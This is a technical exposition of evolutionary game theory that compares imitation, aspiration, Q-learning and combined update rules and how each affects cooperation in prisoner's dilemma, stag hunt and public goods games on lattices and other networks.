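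0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (0.725 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.12

Cooperation now has the higher value, so the player will usually cooperate the next time it sees two cooperators. A best responder would calculate that defecting against the same three cooperators and one defector earns 0.825, which is 0.1 more than cooperating. The Q-learner never makes this comparison. Its value for defection stays at 4.1 until it tries defecting in that state again, and most of the increase in its value for cooperation comes from ending up in a more cooperative neighbourhood.

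### Seven rules on six networks

In 2015, Cimini and Sánchez compared seven update rules in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperated with a probability initially drawn at random between 0 and 1. Under most rules, players revised this probability every ten rounds.

The simulated networks had 1,000 players with ten neighbours each on average. They included a lattice, a random network, a scale-free network and, as the well-mixed comparison, a random network that changed after every round. Cimini and Sánchez added two real networks, one of emails between 1,133 people at a university in Tarragona and one of 10,679 users of the encryption program PGP. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the results were:

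| Rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs? | Outcome | Does the network matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation; Fermi rule with low noise | Yes | Mostly full defection, but some cooperation on networks with hubs | Yes |
| Death-birth rule; unconditional imitation | Yes | Cooperation on all fixed networks, but not in the well-mixed population | Yes |
| Voter model | No | The initial level of cooperation, on average | No |
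| Best response, in small steps | No | All defect | No |
| Bush–Mosteller learning, A = 0.5 | No | 30 to 40 per cent cooperation | No |

The learners cooperated about half the time when their aspiration was between 1 and T. When aspirations adapted to past payoffs, they settled between 0 and 1, and the network still had no effect.

A rough calculation gives a similar level of cooperation for A = 0.5. Suppose everybody cooperates with probability p and meets average neighbours. Cooperators earn 1.5p − 0.5 per neighbour and defectors earn 1.5p. Below p = 1/3, both earn less than 0.5, so cooperators become less likely to cooperate and defectors become more likely to. The two effects balance when p is about 0.28. This result doesn't depend on who is linked to whom.

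Cimini and Sánchez concluded that network reciprocity is absent whenever players ignore their neighbours' payoffs, but only one of the rules they compared, Bush–Mosteller learning, really tests this. Voter-model players ignore all payoffs, and best responders in the prisoner's dilemma defect whatever their neighbours do, so no network could have changed either result. The Bush–Mosteller learners didn't respond to their neighbours' actions either, and the comparison deliberately left out strategies that depend directly on what others did last.

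It also covered only the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, best responders ignore their neighbours' payoffs too, but the lattice determines which patterns they settle into.

### Why aspirations cancel out the network

For aspiration rules, there is a proof. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations*, show that under weak selection, cooperators make up more than half of the population on average if

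1 + S > T

and less than half if 1 + S is smaller than T. This holds on every network in which each player has at least one neighbour, even if some links count for more than others. Players can have different aspirations and different ways of turning dissatisfaction into a probability of switching, provided that they switch less when they are more satisfied.

The argument starts from players who ignore payoffs. They switch actions at random and independently of each other, so any neighbour is equally likely to be cooperating or defecting. When payoffs have a slight influence, one can still use these probabilities to calculate the average payoff per neighbour, which is (1 + S)/2 for cooperation and T/2 for defection anywhere on the network. Players spend more time using the action that satisfies them more. The aspiration level doesn't affect which action this is, because a player judges both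 against the same level.

In the stag hunt, the condition selects the risk-dominant action. In the prisoner's dilemma, 1 + S is always below T, so cooperators are always in the minority. But the minority can be very close to half. If players use average payoffs and the Fermi function, the same reasoning gives a share of cooperators of about

1/2 + β(1 + S − T)/16

For the flatmates' game with β = 0.01, this is 49.9 per cent. We can use the theorem to find which action is more common, but the difference is small under weak selection.

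Imitation rules lead to a similar condition, σ + S > T, where σ depends on the network and the rule. For death-birth updating in a large population where each player has four neighbours, σ is 5/3, which makes cooperation possible in part of the prisoner's dilemma square. For aspiration rules, σ is always 1. Zhou and colleagues confirmed their formula in simulations with β = 0.01 on random, regular and scale-free networks of 1,000 players.

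Network structure still doesn't affect the level of cooperation when players use different aspiration rules. *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* (2018) reports that under weak selection, if some players use one switching function and the rest another, the level of cooperation is the weighted average of the levels in the two uniform populations.

Cooperators can outnumber defectors in the prisoner's dilemma if aspirations depend on the action. When cooperators aspire to A_C and defectors to A_D, the condition becomes

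1 + S > T − 2(A_D − A_C)

In the flatmates' game, defectors would have to aspire to at least 0.5 more per neighbour than cooperators do. They would then be dissatisfied and try cooperating more often. The network still has no effect on this condition.

Weak selection is essential to the proof. Suppose players in the flatmates' game want an average payoff of at least 0.5 and switch whenever they get less. On a four-neighbour lattice, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 0.625 and stays, while one with two earns 0.25 and switches. Neighbours' actions then depend on each other, so the calculation, which assumes they are independent, no longer applies.

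Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, found that even in well-mixed populations, which have no network structure, aspiration can disfavour a strategy that imitation favours when games have more than two players. Numerical results under strong selection agreed with their weak-selection condition.

### Q-learners on lattices

Some Q-learners behave much as Cimini and Sánchez would predict. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) had Q-learners play the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, knowing only their own payoff and last action. On a full lattice, cooperation was low but did not disappear as T increased, and cooperators did not form protective clusters.

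Mangold and colleagues think some cooperation survives because players learn that nobody earns anything when everybody defects. A simpler explanation is that players surrounded by defectors are indifferent, because when S = 0 they earn nothing whether they cooperate or defect. This would also explain why cooperation increased when many sites were empty, since isolated players earn nothing whatever they do.

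They then replaced the choice between cooperating and defecting with a choice between copying the best-earning neighbour and moving to an empty site. With this change, players could use their neighbours' payoffs, and cooperative clusters appeared when movement was slow and just under 60 per cent of the sites were occupied. But cooperation collapsed at most other densities and speeds of movement.

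*Reputation in public goods cooperation* (Xie and Szolnoki, 2025) also found cooperation without large clusters, this time in public goods games. Players have reputations and use double Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that avoids overestimating the value of actions. Cooperation improved considerably, but Xie and Szolnoki report that network reciprocity was absent. A calculation that ignores the spatial arrangement of players supported their results.

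The outcome changes when learners can see what their neighbours do. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines each learner's state as the number of cooperators among the player and its four nearest neighbours. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, about 47 per cent of the players on a 100 × 100 lattice cooperated, whereas a best responder in the same game would always defect. Once T was above about 1.18 and S below −0.18, all players defected.

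In the same game, the network affects cooperation even though no player sees a neighbour's payoff. Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 and found that cooperation was highest with three neighbours on a lattice and four on scale-free networks. Players with one neighbour cooperated only when they explored, and players with twelve rarely cooperated for more than one round in a row.

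Ku and colleagues interpret the number of neighbours as an amount of information. A player with twelve neighbours has 13 states to learn about, many of which seldom occur. But each player also has more partners, so any one player makes up a smaller part of each neighbour's surroundings. Cooperating would then do less to change how a neighbour behaves, and reciprocity might weaken even if the information were just as easy to use. The simulations don't separate these two explanations.

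On the scale-free networks, hubs almost never cooperated, while players with few neighbours often did. Imitation usually produces the opposite pattern, because a cooperating hub can earn a lot from its many encounters, which leads its neighbours to copy it. The Q-learners don't copy their neighbours, but they also receive average rather than total payoffs. This removes the hubs' earnings advantage and may explain part of the contrast.

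### Where do the clusters come from?

Several studies that report cooperative clusters reward learners for more than their own payoff. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), the reward combines payoff with reputation. The reputation term gives cooperators an advantage at the border with defectors, and cooperation increases with its weight. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), players cooperate to build a reputation, and when reputations in the neighbourhood are high, the neighbours' average payoff counts for more in each player's reward. These players don't learn only from their own payoffs, so their behaviour doesn't contradict Cimini and Sánchez.

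Other cases are closer to an exception. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2024) describes learners who take their neighbours into account, and finds three levels of cooperation, with different spatial patterns, as contributions become more productive. According to Zheng and colleagues, a chessboard-like pattern helps cooperation start in this model but makes the later change to high cooperation harder. They also describe a model that uses neural networks instead of a table of values. In that model, raising the discount factor made cooperative clusters grow until everybody cooperated. In another model, by Wang, Shi and Zhou, spatial reciprocity appeared only if players interacted and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

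Why would caring about the future help? Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, give an exact answer for two Q-learners who remember what both did in the previous round. Win-stay-lose-shift is stable if

γ > c/(b − c)

where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. For the flatmates, γ must be above 0.5. Skipping one cleaning session saves 15 minutes, but then neither cleans next time, and the flatmate who skipped loses the 30 minutes that mutual cleaning would have brought. Without any memory of the previous round, there is no such consequence, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium in which both players choose their best action.

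Reciprocity is harder to sustain on a lattice than between two players. The same formula implies that two learners with γ = 0.9 could sustain cooperation down to S = −0.9, because c/(b − c) equals −S on the common scale. Zhao and colleagues used the same γ, but their lattice players all defected once S was below about −0.18. A lattice player uses one action against all four neighbours and sees only how many of them cooperated. Defecting in response to one defector therefore also harms the cooperators, who may defect in turn.

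A high discount factor doesn't help in every model. In *Shaping the learning signal*, a larger discount factor γ strengthens the effect of reputation up to a point, but the benefit disappears when γ is very large, because distant rewards then count almost as much as the immediate advantage at the border. The benefit also disappears when the learning rate α is very small, because the advantage then spreads too slowly. Above that range, a higher α reduces the benefit, because the latest reward replaces more of what the player had learned about reputation.

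This makes it hard to attribute the differences between lattice studies to any one feature. Mangold and colleagues' players see less than Zhao and colleagues' players, but they also learn much faster, with α = 0.75 instead of 0.1, and play a different game. A clean test would change only the state.

Exploration is another complication. Geng and colleagues found that even in a one-shot game, learners who start with optimistic values can keep cooperating if

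ε < 1 − √(c/b)

They cooperate only because they don't try defection often enough to learn that it pays more. For T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, b/c is 11 and the limit is about 0.7, while Ku and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both set ε to 0.01. The formula doesn't cover lattices or learners who see their neighbours, so it doesn't show that cooperation in these two studies has the same cause. Raising ε would help check whether it does.

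Geng and colleagues also studied groups on a network. In an ordinary public goods game, defection was again the only equilibrium. Cooperation could become stable if defection damaged the environment, so that contributions multiplied by r_A in good times and only by r_B in bad times. Everybody cooperating was then stable if the group size k was below

r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so groups of four can cooperate but groups of five can't. Group size matters here, but clustering does not appear in the condition. Players cooperate to avoid the bad state.

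### A ceiling on cooperation among imitators

So far, ignoring others' payoffs has mostly removed a possible benefit to cooperation. *The Cooperation Ceiling* describes a situation in which looking at them does harm. It calls a rule purely extrinsic if three conditions hold:

- The chance of switching depends only on what players earn at present.
- Players become more likely to adopt an action when its current users earn more, and no more likely to when anybody else earns more.
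- The rule has no built-in preference for either action.

The Moran process and pairwise imitation with the Fermi function both depend on other players' payoffs. Under a purely intrinsic rule, such as aspiration or introspection, only the player's own payoffs matter, and a higher current payoff makes switching less likely.

The theorem applies to games in which every defector earns more than every cooperator, whatever the mix of actions. It assumes that random mutations favour neither action and that, when everybody earns the same, starting with more cooperators never leads to fewer of them later. Under these conditions, a purely extrinsic rule can't produce an average share of cooperators above one half.

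The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one in which everybody earns the same as the real population's lowest-earning defector. In any state, this change raises every cooperator's payoff and no defector's, so players become more likely to switch to cooperation and less likely to switch to defection. The two actions are interchangeable in the imaginary population, so half of its members cooperate on average. If both populations start in the same state, we can match their random events so that the real population never has more cooperators than the imaginary one. The real population's long-run average share of cooperators therefore can't exceed one half.

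A public goods game shows how restrictive this is. Eight players can each contribute 1, and the pot is multiplied by r = 12 and shared equally. If four contribute, everybody receives 6, so contributors net 5 and defectors 6. A defector who started contributing would net 6.5, and a contributor who stopped would net 4.5. Everybody therefore does best by contributing. But an imitator sees only that defectors earn 6 and contributors 5, and tends to defect.

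The gap between their payoffs is 1 for any value of r, so under the Fermi rule, making contributions more productive doesn't increase cooperation. An introspective player compares the 6 it would earn by not contributing with the 6.5 it would earn by contributing, and tends to contribute.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* tested this with two to eight players who contributed unequal amounts. The table shows how often the average share of cooperators was above one half, across 28,000 parameter combinations for each rule except aspiration, which had 280,000.

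| Rule | r below the number of players | r above the number of players |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi imitation | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 0% | 90% |

The missing 10 per cent is probably due to the choice of β, because one of its ten values was 0, at which players ignore payoffs and cooperate half the time. In simulations with 100 players, cooperation still clearly exceeded one half under introspection when r was high enough, but only slightly under aspiration. Aspiration works best when A lies between what a defector and a contributor would earn. If A is lower, defectors are content to keep defecting, and if it is higher, nobody is satisfied with either action.

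When players look only at their own payoffs, cooperation rises above one half only if the multiplication factor r is larger than the group size. Each player then gets back more from their own contribution than they put in, so there is no longer a social dilemma. When r is smaller, cooperation stays at or below one half under all four rules. The result is a good reason not to use imitation to model groups in which people can work out what is best for themselves, but it doesn't show that introspection or aspiration overcomes the temptation to defect.

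The theorem also assumes a well-mixed population, although its members can be unequal. On a network, its main condition often fails because clustered cooperators can earn more than the defectors around them. Cooperation among imitators can then exceed one half in the prisoner's dilemma, for example under death-birth updating when b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. Cooperation among introspective players can't exceed one half on any network, because defecting always earns them more against their current neighbours. Under weak selection, the same limit applies to aspiration players who judge both actions by the same standard.

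## What happens when one player combines two rules?

A player can combine two update rules by chance or in sequence. A player who combines them by chance uses one rule with probability q at each revision and the other rule the rest of the time, so any switch that either rule permits is possible. A player who combines them in sequence uses one rule to decide whether to change strategy and the other to decide which strategy to adopt, so a switch is possible only if both rules permit it. In all the models below, every player uses the same combined rule, unlike in populations where some players use one rule and some use another.

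### Imperfect imitation

Unconditional imitators have to see every neighbour's strategy and earnings without error. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, relaxed this requirement by letting players use the replicator rule with probability q and unconditional imitation otherwise. In their main example, 10,000 players, half of them cooperating at the start, play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.7 on an eight-neighbour lattice. Everybody ends up defecting when players use only one of the rules, but almost everybody ends up cooperating over a wide range of intermediate values of q.

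The explanation lies at the borders of clusters. On a straight border in this game, a cooperator earns 5 + 3S = 2.9 and the defector opposite earns 3T = 3.3. Unconditional imitation leaves such a border where it is, because the defector has no better-earning neighbour and the cooperator follows the cooperators behind it, who earn 8. Occasional use of the replicator rule gets the border moving:

1. A border cooperator uses the replicator rule and copies a defector. This happens about once in a hundred revisions under that rule, and it leaves a gap in the row.
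2. A defector diagonally opposite the gap now has two cooperating neighbours instead of three, so it earns only 2.2. If it uses the replicator rule, it may copy a cooperator who earns 2.9. It then stands one step ahead of the row.
3. The next defector along the border now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.4. But the cooperator opposite has six and earns 6 + 2S = 4.6. If the defector uses unconditional imitation, it switches at once.
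4. The defector after that is now in the same position, and so on along the row.

The first two steps are slow, but the advance along the row is fast. Both slow steps need the replicator rule, so their frequency is proportional to q², and cooperation takes ever longer to spread as q approaches 0. Unconditional imitation also returns a player in the gap to cooperation, because the cooperators behind earn more.

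Cooperators can spread in this way if 6 + 2S > 4T, that is, 2T − S < 3. Under unconditional imitation alone, the condition is T − S < 5/3. At T = 1.1, cooperators can spread down to S = −0.8 with the mixture, compared with −0.57 under unconditional imitation alone. The advantage disappears at T = 4/3. Above that value, a defector in a gap with six cooperating neighbours earns more than 8, the most that any cooperator can earn, so unconditional imitation spreads defection from the gap instead of closing it.

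In 1994, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May relaxed unconditional imitation by making players more likely, but not certain, to copy better earners. Cooperation fell steadily as they relaxed the rule further. Roca and colleagues instead keep unconditional imitation as the fast rule and add a slower one that disturbs the borders. The Moran rule works about as well as the replicator rule as the slower rule, and even copying a random neighbour works if players do it rarely.

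The mixture also produces almost full cooperation in the stag hunt on lattices and in the snowdrift game on scale-free networks. On lattices, whether players revise together or in turn has a small effect. Averaged over the prisoner's dilemma square, cooperation peaks at a particular q when all players revise together, and stays near its highest level over a wide range of q when they revise in turn. On scale-free networks, the two timings give very different results, especially when q is small.

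### Copying anyone some of the time

In *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014), Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues studied players who copy a random neighbour with probability q, as in the voter model, and otherwise use a payoff-based rule. They examined the whole range of q. They interpreted random copying as a response to social pressure, in which a player follows a neighbour without considering what anyone earns.

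Vilone and colleagues simulated 3,000 players on random and scale-free networks. They set T to 1.4 and S to 0, and varied the payoff for mutual defection from 0 to 0.5. On the common scale, a payoff of 0.05 gives T = 1.42 and S = −0.05, and a payoff of 0.4 gives T = 1.67 and S = −0.67. Most runs ended with everybody choosing the same action, so the level of cooperation usually means the share of runs that ended in full cooperation.

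The effect of random copying depended on the payoff-based rule. The defector from the earlier comparison of imitation rules helps explain why. Two of its four neighbours cooperate, so if it copies a random neighbour, it becomes a cooperator with probability 0.5. The other chances are:

| Payoff-based rule | Chance of becoming a cooperator | Chance with 10 per cent random copying | Effect of random copying in the simulations |
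|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | 1 | 0.95 | Cooperation rises slightly at low q, then falls |
| Replicator rule | 0.01 | 0.06 | Cooperation falls rapidly |
| Moran rule, leaving out the player's own strategy | 0.64 | 0.63 | Little change at first, then a slow fall |

Under unconditional imitation, players switch with certainty, so a little random copying mainly disturbs borders that would otherwise stay frozen, as in imperfect imitation. Under the replicator rule, borders already move, but players switch so rarely that even a small share of random copying causes most switches. At 10 per cent, random copying accounts for about six in seven of this defector's switches to cooperation. Payoffs then have little influence on who copies whom, and the replicator mixture reached full cooperation in at most 15 per cent of runs.

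The Moran rule already resembles random copying, so adding more random copying has less effect. Vilone and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of this effect. They first describe it as slightly favourable or neutral, but conclude that random copying reduces cooperation unless the payoff-based rule is a "greedy" one such as unconditional imitation.

Unconditional imitation was also the only rule under which cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely. They did so when the payoff for mutual defection was low and q was high. The time the players took to settle on one action then grew exponentially with population size.

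Pereda and Vilone (2017), in *Social Pressure and Environmental Effects on Networks*, used the same mixture of unconditional imitation and random copying in a weak prisoner's dilemma. In their game, a player's temptation to defect falls as more neighbours watch. Some cooperation survived at q = 0.3, but much less at q = 0.5. Being watched made a difference only at q = 0.3 on random networks. In this model too, frequent random copying overrode the influence of payoffs.

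### Imitating only when dissatisfied

Win-stay-lose-learn applies an aspiration rule first and pairwise imitation second. A player who earns at least the aspiration level keeps its strategy. A player who earns less may copy a random neighbour, with a probability given by the Fermi rule, whereas under win-stay-lose-shift it would switch to the other action.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, tested the rule in the weak prisoner's dilemma on a four-neighbour lattice, with K = 0.1. They express the aspiration A per neighbour, so a player needs a total of 4A. Starting with half of the players cooperating, the results were:

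| A | Cooperating neighbours that satisfy a cooperator | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50%, whatever T is |
| 0.2 | 1 | 47%, whatever T is |
| 0.4 | 2 | About 70% up to T = 1.6, then much lower |
| 0.6 | 3 | Almost 100% up to T = 1.2, then lower |
| 0.8 | 4 | Cooperation fails even when T is only slightly above 1 |
| 2 | Never satisfied | Cooperators survive only below T = 1.05, as under ordinary imitation |

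A square block of four cooperators shows how an intermediate aspiration helps. Let T = 1.2 and A = 0.4, so a player needs 1.6 to be satisfied. Each cooperator in the block earns 2, while each defector beside the block earns only 1.2. These dissatisfied defectors pick a cooperator one time in four and then almost certainly copy it.

Cooperation would start to spread from such a block under ordinary imitation too. But as the cluster grows, some defectors gain two cooperating neighbours and earn 2.4. A cooperator at a corner of the cluster earns only 2, so an ordinary imitator there may copy such a defector. Under win-stay-lose-learn, the corner cooperator is satisfied, so it doesn't compare payoffs.

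The same rule keeps some players defecting. With A = 0.4, a defector with two cooperating neighbours is satisfied as well, which helps explain why cooperation stops at about 70 per cent. With A = 0.6, a player needs 2.4 to be satisfied, so this defector is dissatisfied as long as T is below 1.2, and almost all players end up cooperating. The drop at T = 1.6 for A = 0.4 occurs because a defector with only one cooperating neighbour then becomes satisfied.

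Liu and colleagues describe the benefit as independent of the initial conditions, but this cannot be true at low aspirations, where the outcome depends mostly on the starting arrangement. With A = 0, nobody changes strategy, so the share of cooperators stays at its initial 50 per cent. With A = 0.2, only cooperators with no cooperating neighbours switch. These cooperators make up 1/32 of the population in a random arrangement, or about 3 per cent, which accounts for the fall from 50 to 47 per cent.

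Cooperation also depends on aspirations staying modest. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, let each player's aspiration move 1 per cent of the way towards the player's latest payoff each round. With T = 1.2 and an initial aspiration of 0.4 per neighbour, cooperators took over most of the lattice within about 100 rounds but had almost disappeared by round 200. Players who had long been surrounded by cooperators had come to expect a total payoff of nearly 4. When one neighbour defected, they earned 3, became dissatisfied and could copy the defector, which disappointed their other neighbours. Some cooperation could survive, but only if more than 95 per cent of players cooperated at the start.

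A higher temptation prevented this collapse. At T = 1.6 and above, a defector with one cooperating neighbour was satisfied from the start, so it did not switch back and forth. Its neighbours' payoffs stayed steady, and more than 20 per cent of the players kept cooperating.

### The two-round rule

Kroumi (2020), in *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, derives a formula for a less strict version of the same idea. In the first round, a player applies an ordinary aspiration rule to its average payoff per neighbour. If the result is to change, the player adopts a neighbour's strategy by death-birth updating in the second round. Under weak selection, even a satisfied player goes on to the second round almost half the time.

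Let A_C and A_D be the average aspirations of cooperators and defectors. In a large population where each player has k neighbours, and a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour b, cooperation wins if

(A_D − A_C) + 2b/k > 3c

Winning here means that a single cooperator's strategy takes over a population of defectors more often than it would by chance, while a single defector's strategy takes over a population of cooperators less often. The condition is easier to interpret in a rearranged form:

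(A_D − A_C − c) + 2(b/k − c) > 0

The first bracket is positive when a pure aspiration rule would favour cooperation, and the second when death-birth updating would. The combined rule adds the two effects and gives the second twice the weight. Three cases follow:

- If cooperators and defectors have the same average aspiration, b/c must exceed 1.5k.
- If players aspire to the highest payoff that their own strategy can bring, A_D − A_C equals c, and b/c must exceed k, exactly as under death-birth updating.
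- In a large well-mixed population, 2b/k vanishes, and defectors must aspire to more than 3c above what cooperators do.

Adding an aspiration to death-birth updating therefore makes cooperation easier only if defectors aspire to at least c more than cooperators. If their aspirations are equal, it makes cooperation harder. With four neighbours, the threshold then rises from 4 to 6, the same as under proportional imitation.

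Adding imitation to an aspiration rule can also make it harder for cooperation to win. In the flatmates' game on a four-neighbour network, death-birth updating favours defection. Cooperation wins there under the two-round rule only if defectors' aspirations exceed cooperators' by more than 0.75 per neighbour, compared with 0.5 under aspiration alone.

Kroumi also gives a condition for other games. With equal aspirations, cooperation does better than defection if σ + S > T, where σ = (3k + 2)/(3k − 2). For four neighbours, σ is 1.4, between 1 for pure aspiration rules and 5/3 for death-birth updating. So the network still matters, but less than when players only imitate.

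### Rational imitation

A satisfied player under the last two rules may decline to imitate, but a dissatisfied one may still copy a strategy that lowers its own payoff. Govaert, Ramazi and Cao (2021), in *Rationality, Imitation and Rational Imitation in Spatial Public Goods Games*, studied a rule that prevents this. Rational imitators copy a successful neighbour only if the copied action would earn them more. In the formal definition by Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, each revision has two steps:

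1. Find the highest earner among the player and its neighbours, as under unconditional imitation.
2. Work out what that player's action would earn against one's own neighbours if they did not change. Adopt the action if it would raise one's payoff, and otherwise keep the present one.

On a four-neighbour lattice, the expectation test in the second step has the following effects in the flatmates' game, where T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, and in a stag hunt with T = 0.5 and S = −0.4:

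| Game | Player | Earns now | Best-earning neighbour | Would earn after copying | Copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmates | Defector on a straight border | 1.5 | Cooperator, 2.5 | −0.5 | No |
| Flatmates | Cooperator next to a lone defector | 2.5 | Defector, 6 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Defector on a straight border | 0.5 | Cooperator, 2.6 | −0.2 | No |
| Stag hunt | Defector at a kink | 1 | Cooperator, 2.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
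| Stag hunt | Cooperator surrounded by defectors | −1.6 | Defector, 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

An unconditional imitator would switch in all five cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more against any combination of neighbours, so the test blocks every switch to cooperation and allows every switch to defection. Clusters of cooperators can survive where each cooperator's best-earning neighbour also cooperates, but they can never grow. Network reciprocity depends on switches that lower a player's immediate payoff, and the test rules these out.

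In the stag hunt, the test blocks only some switches to cooperation, and imitation blocks some switches to defection that a best responder would make. Suppose S is −0.6 instead of −0.4. A cooperator at a kink earns 0.8 and would earn 1 by defecting, so a best responder would defect. But a rational imitator keeps cooperating, because its best-earning neighbour is a cooperator inside the cluster, who earns 4. On a four-neighbour lattice, the kinks in the border of a large cluster of cooperators therefore advance when cooperation is risk-dominant and stay put when it isn't. Under myopic best response, they would retreat when cooperation isn't risk-dominant.

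This protection is weaker than ordinary imitation can provide on a lattice with triangles. In the eight-neighbour stag hunt with T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, the replicator rule led to full cooperation. A rational imitator in the same game switches to cooperation only if at least six of its neighbours cooperate, so a defector at a kink, which has only four cooperating neighbours, does not switch.

### Public goods under rational imitation

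Govaert and colleagues compared rational imitation with best response and plain imitation in public goods games on networks. Best response typically leads to an equilibrium with payoffs far below what the group could achieve. Imitation can sustain more cooperation, but the players may never stop switching strategies. Govaert and colleagues proved that rational imitators always reach a stable state in finite time, on any network, and found that they can reach high cooperation even when the multiplication factor r is small.

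The proof of stability has a simple counterpart in the version of the game that Sakhaei and colleagues describe. Every player hosts one game with all its neighbours and joins the games that they host. A cooperator contributes c to each of these games, so a player's gain or loss from contributing doesn't depend on what the others do. A player who gains by contributing can only switch to cooperation, and any other player can only switch to defection. Nobody switches more than once, so the population must settle.

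A similar argument applies to the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. If players revise one at a time, every switch raises the switching player's payoff and therefore the network's total U. Since U cannot rise forever, the switching must eventually stop.

On a four-neighbour lattice, each player takes part in five games with five players each. Contributing to all of them takes 5c and returns rc, so the player gains only if r is above 5. (Sakhaei and colleagues give this threshold as 25, the square of the group size, but that leaves out the player's returns from the neighbours' games.) When r is below 5, no defector passes the expectation test, so any cooperation in the stable state must come from players who cooperated at the start and never had reason to copy a defector.

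New cooperators can appear at lower r when players have unequal numbers of neighbours, because small groups return a larger share of each contribution to the player who made it. Suppose one player has four neighbours who have no other links. The central player plays in its own five-player game and four two-player games. It contributes 5c in total and gets back (1/5 + 4/2)rc = 2.2rc, so it gains by contributing once r is above about 2.3. Each neighbour gains by contributing once r is above about 2.9.

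A stable state under rational imitation need not be a Nash equilibrium, because players use the expectation test only to accept or reject a strategy they found by imitation. If everybody cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, each player could gain by defecting but has no defector to copy. The same problem arises in the snowdrift game if everybody defects, since each player could gain by cooperating but has no cooperator to copy.

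### Which imitation results carry over?

Under all five combined rules, players still adopt only strategies they find in their neighbourhood, so a strategy that has died out never returns. The other results carry over less consistently, and the evidence covers different games and networks.

| Combined rule | Imitation results that carry over | What changes or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation and replicator rule | Clustering; high cooperation in the stag hunt on lattices; cooperation in a large part of the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperators can spread at lower S when T is below 4/3, but defectors can break up clusters above it |
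| Unconditional imitation and random copying | Cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas on networks, if random copying is infrequent | Most populations end up with a single action; stag hunt and snowdrift game untested |
| Win-stay-lose-learn | Clustering; cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma, up to higher T than under pairwise imitation | The starting arrangement decides the outcome at low aspirations; games with S other than 0 untested |
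| Two-round rule | A threshold for b/c that rises with the number of neighbours; an advantage for cooperation in the stag hunt | Unequal aspirations shift the threshold and can favour cooperation even in a well-mixed population |
| Rational imitation | Survival of clusters; growth of clusters in some stag hunts | Clusters cannot grow in the prisoner's dilemma, however large b/c is |

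## What happens when imitators and other learners share a network?

In a mixed population, an imitator may copy an action from a neighbour who uses a different rule and chose it for different reasons. In most such models, players keep their rule for the whole run, but in *Imitate or innovate* (2018) they can also adopt a neighbour's rule.

### Logit players in a well-mixed population

Amaral and Javarone let a fixed share α of the players use the logit rule and the rest use pairwise imitation, with K = 0.1 for both. They started with a well-mixed population. Let ρ be the share of cooperators and F the Fermi probability of choosing cooperation, given the difference between the average payoffs of the two actions, ρ(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)S. Their equation then simplifies to

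change in ρ = (1 − α)ρ(1 − ρ)(2F − 1) + α(F − ρ)

The first term comes from imitation and is zero when everybody uses the same action. The second comes from the logit players, who pull the share of cooperators towards F. For T = 1.5, the share settles at the following levels:

| Logit players | Cooperators, S = 0 | Weighted average of the two pure populations, S = 0 | Cooperators, S = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
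| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 11% | 2% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 20% | 12% | 0.3% |
| All | 24% | 24% | 0.7% |

When S is 0, a half-and-half mixture behaves much more like a population of logit players than one of imitators. Cooperators and defectors earn almost the same when cooperators are rare, so imitators are slow to drop the cooperation that logit players keep reintroducing. When S is −0.5, cooperators earn 0.5 less regardless of how many there are, so imitators drop cooperation quickly and the mixture behaves almost exactly like the weighted average of the two populations.

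Below T = 1, imitators alone would all cooperate, and each additional logit player lowers cooperation instead of raising it. At T = 1 and S = 0, half of the players cooperate regardless of the mix of imitators and logit players.

The equation uses one share of cooperators for both kinds of player, so strictly it describes a mixed rule in which every player uses the logit rule with probability α. Tracking the two kinds separately lowers the calculated share of cooperators for the half-and-half mixture with S = 0 from 20 to 18 per cent. About 29 per cent of the logit players then cooperate, but only 8 per cent of the imitators.

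### Less cooperation than in either pure population

On a four-neighbour lattice with 10,000 players, a mix of imitators and logit players can cooperate less than a population of either type alone. Amaral and Javarone found this at S = 0 for T between about 0.8 and 1.04. In this range, cooperation falls when a few logit players join a population of imitators, then rises again as logit players become the majority. Cooperation among imitators alone collapses at the upper end of the range. Above it, adding logit players to a population of imitators cannot reduce cooperation because there is none, and a population of only logit players always cooperates more than a mixed one.

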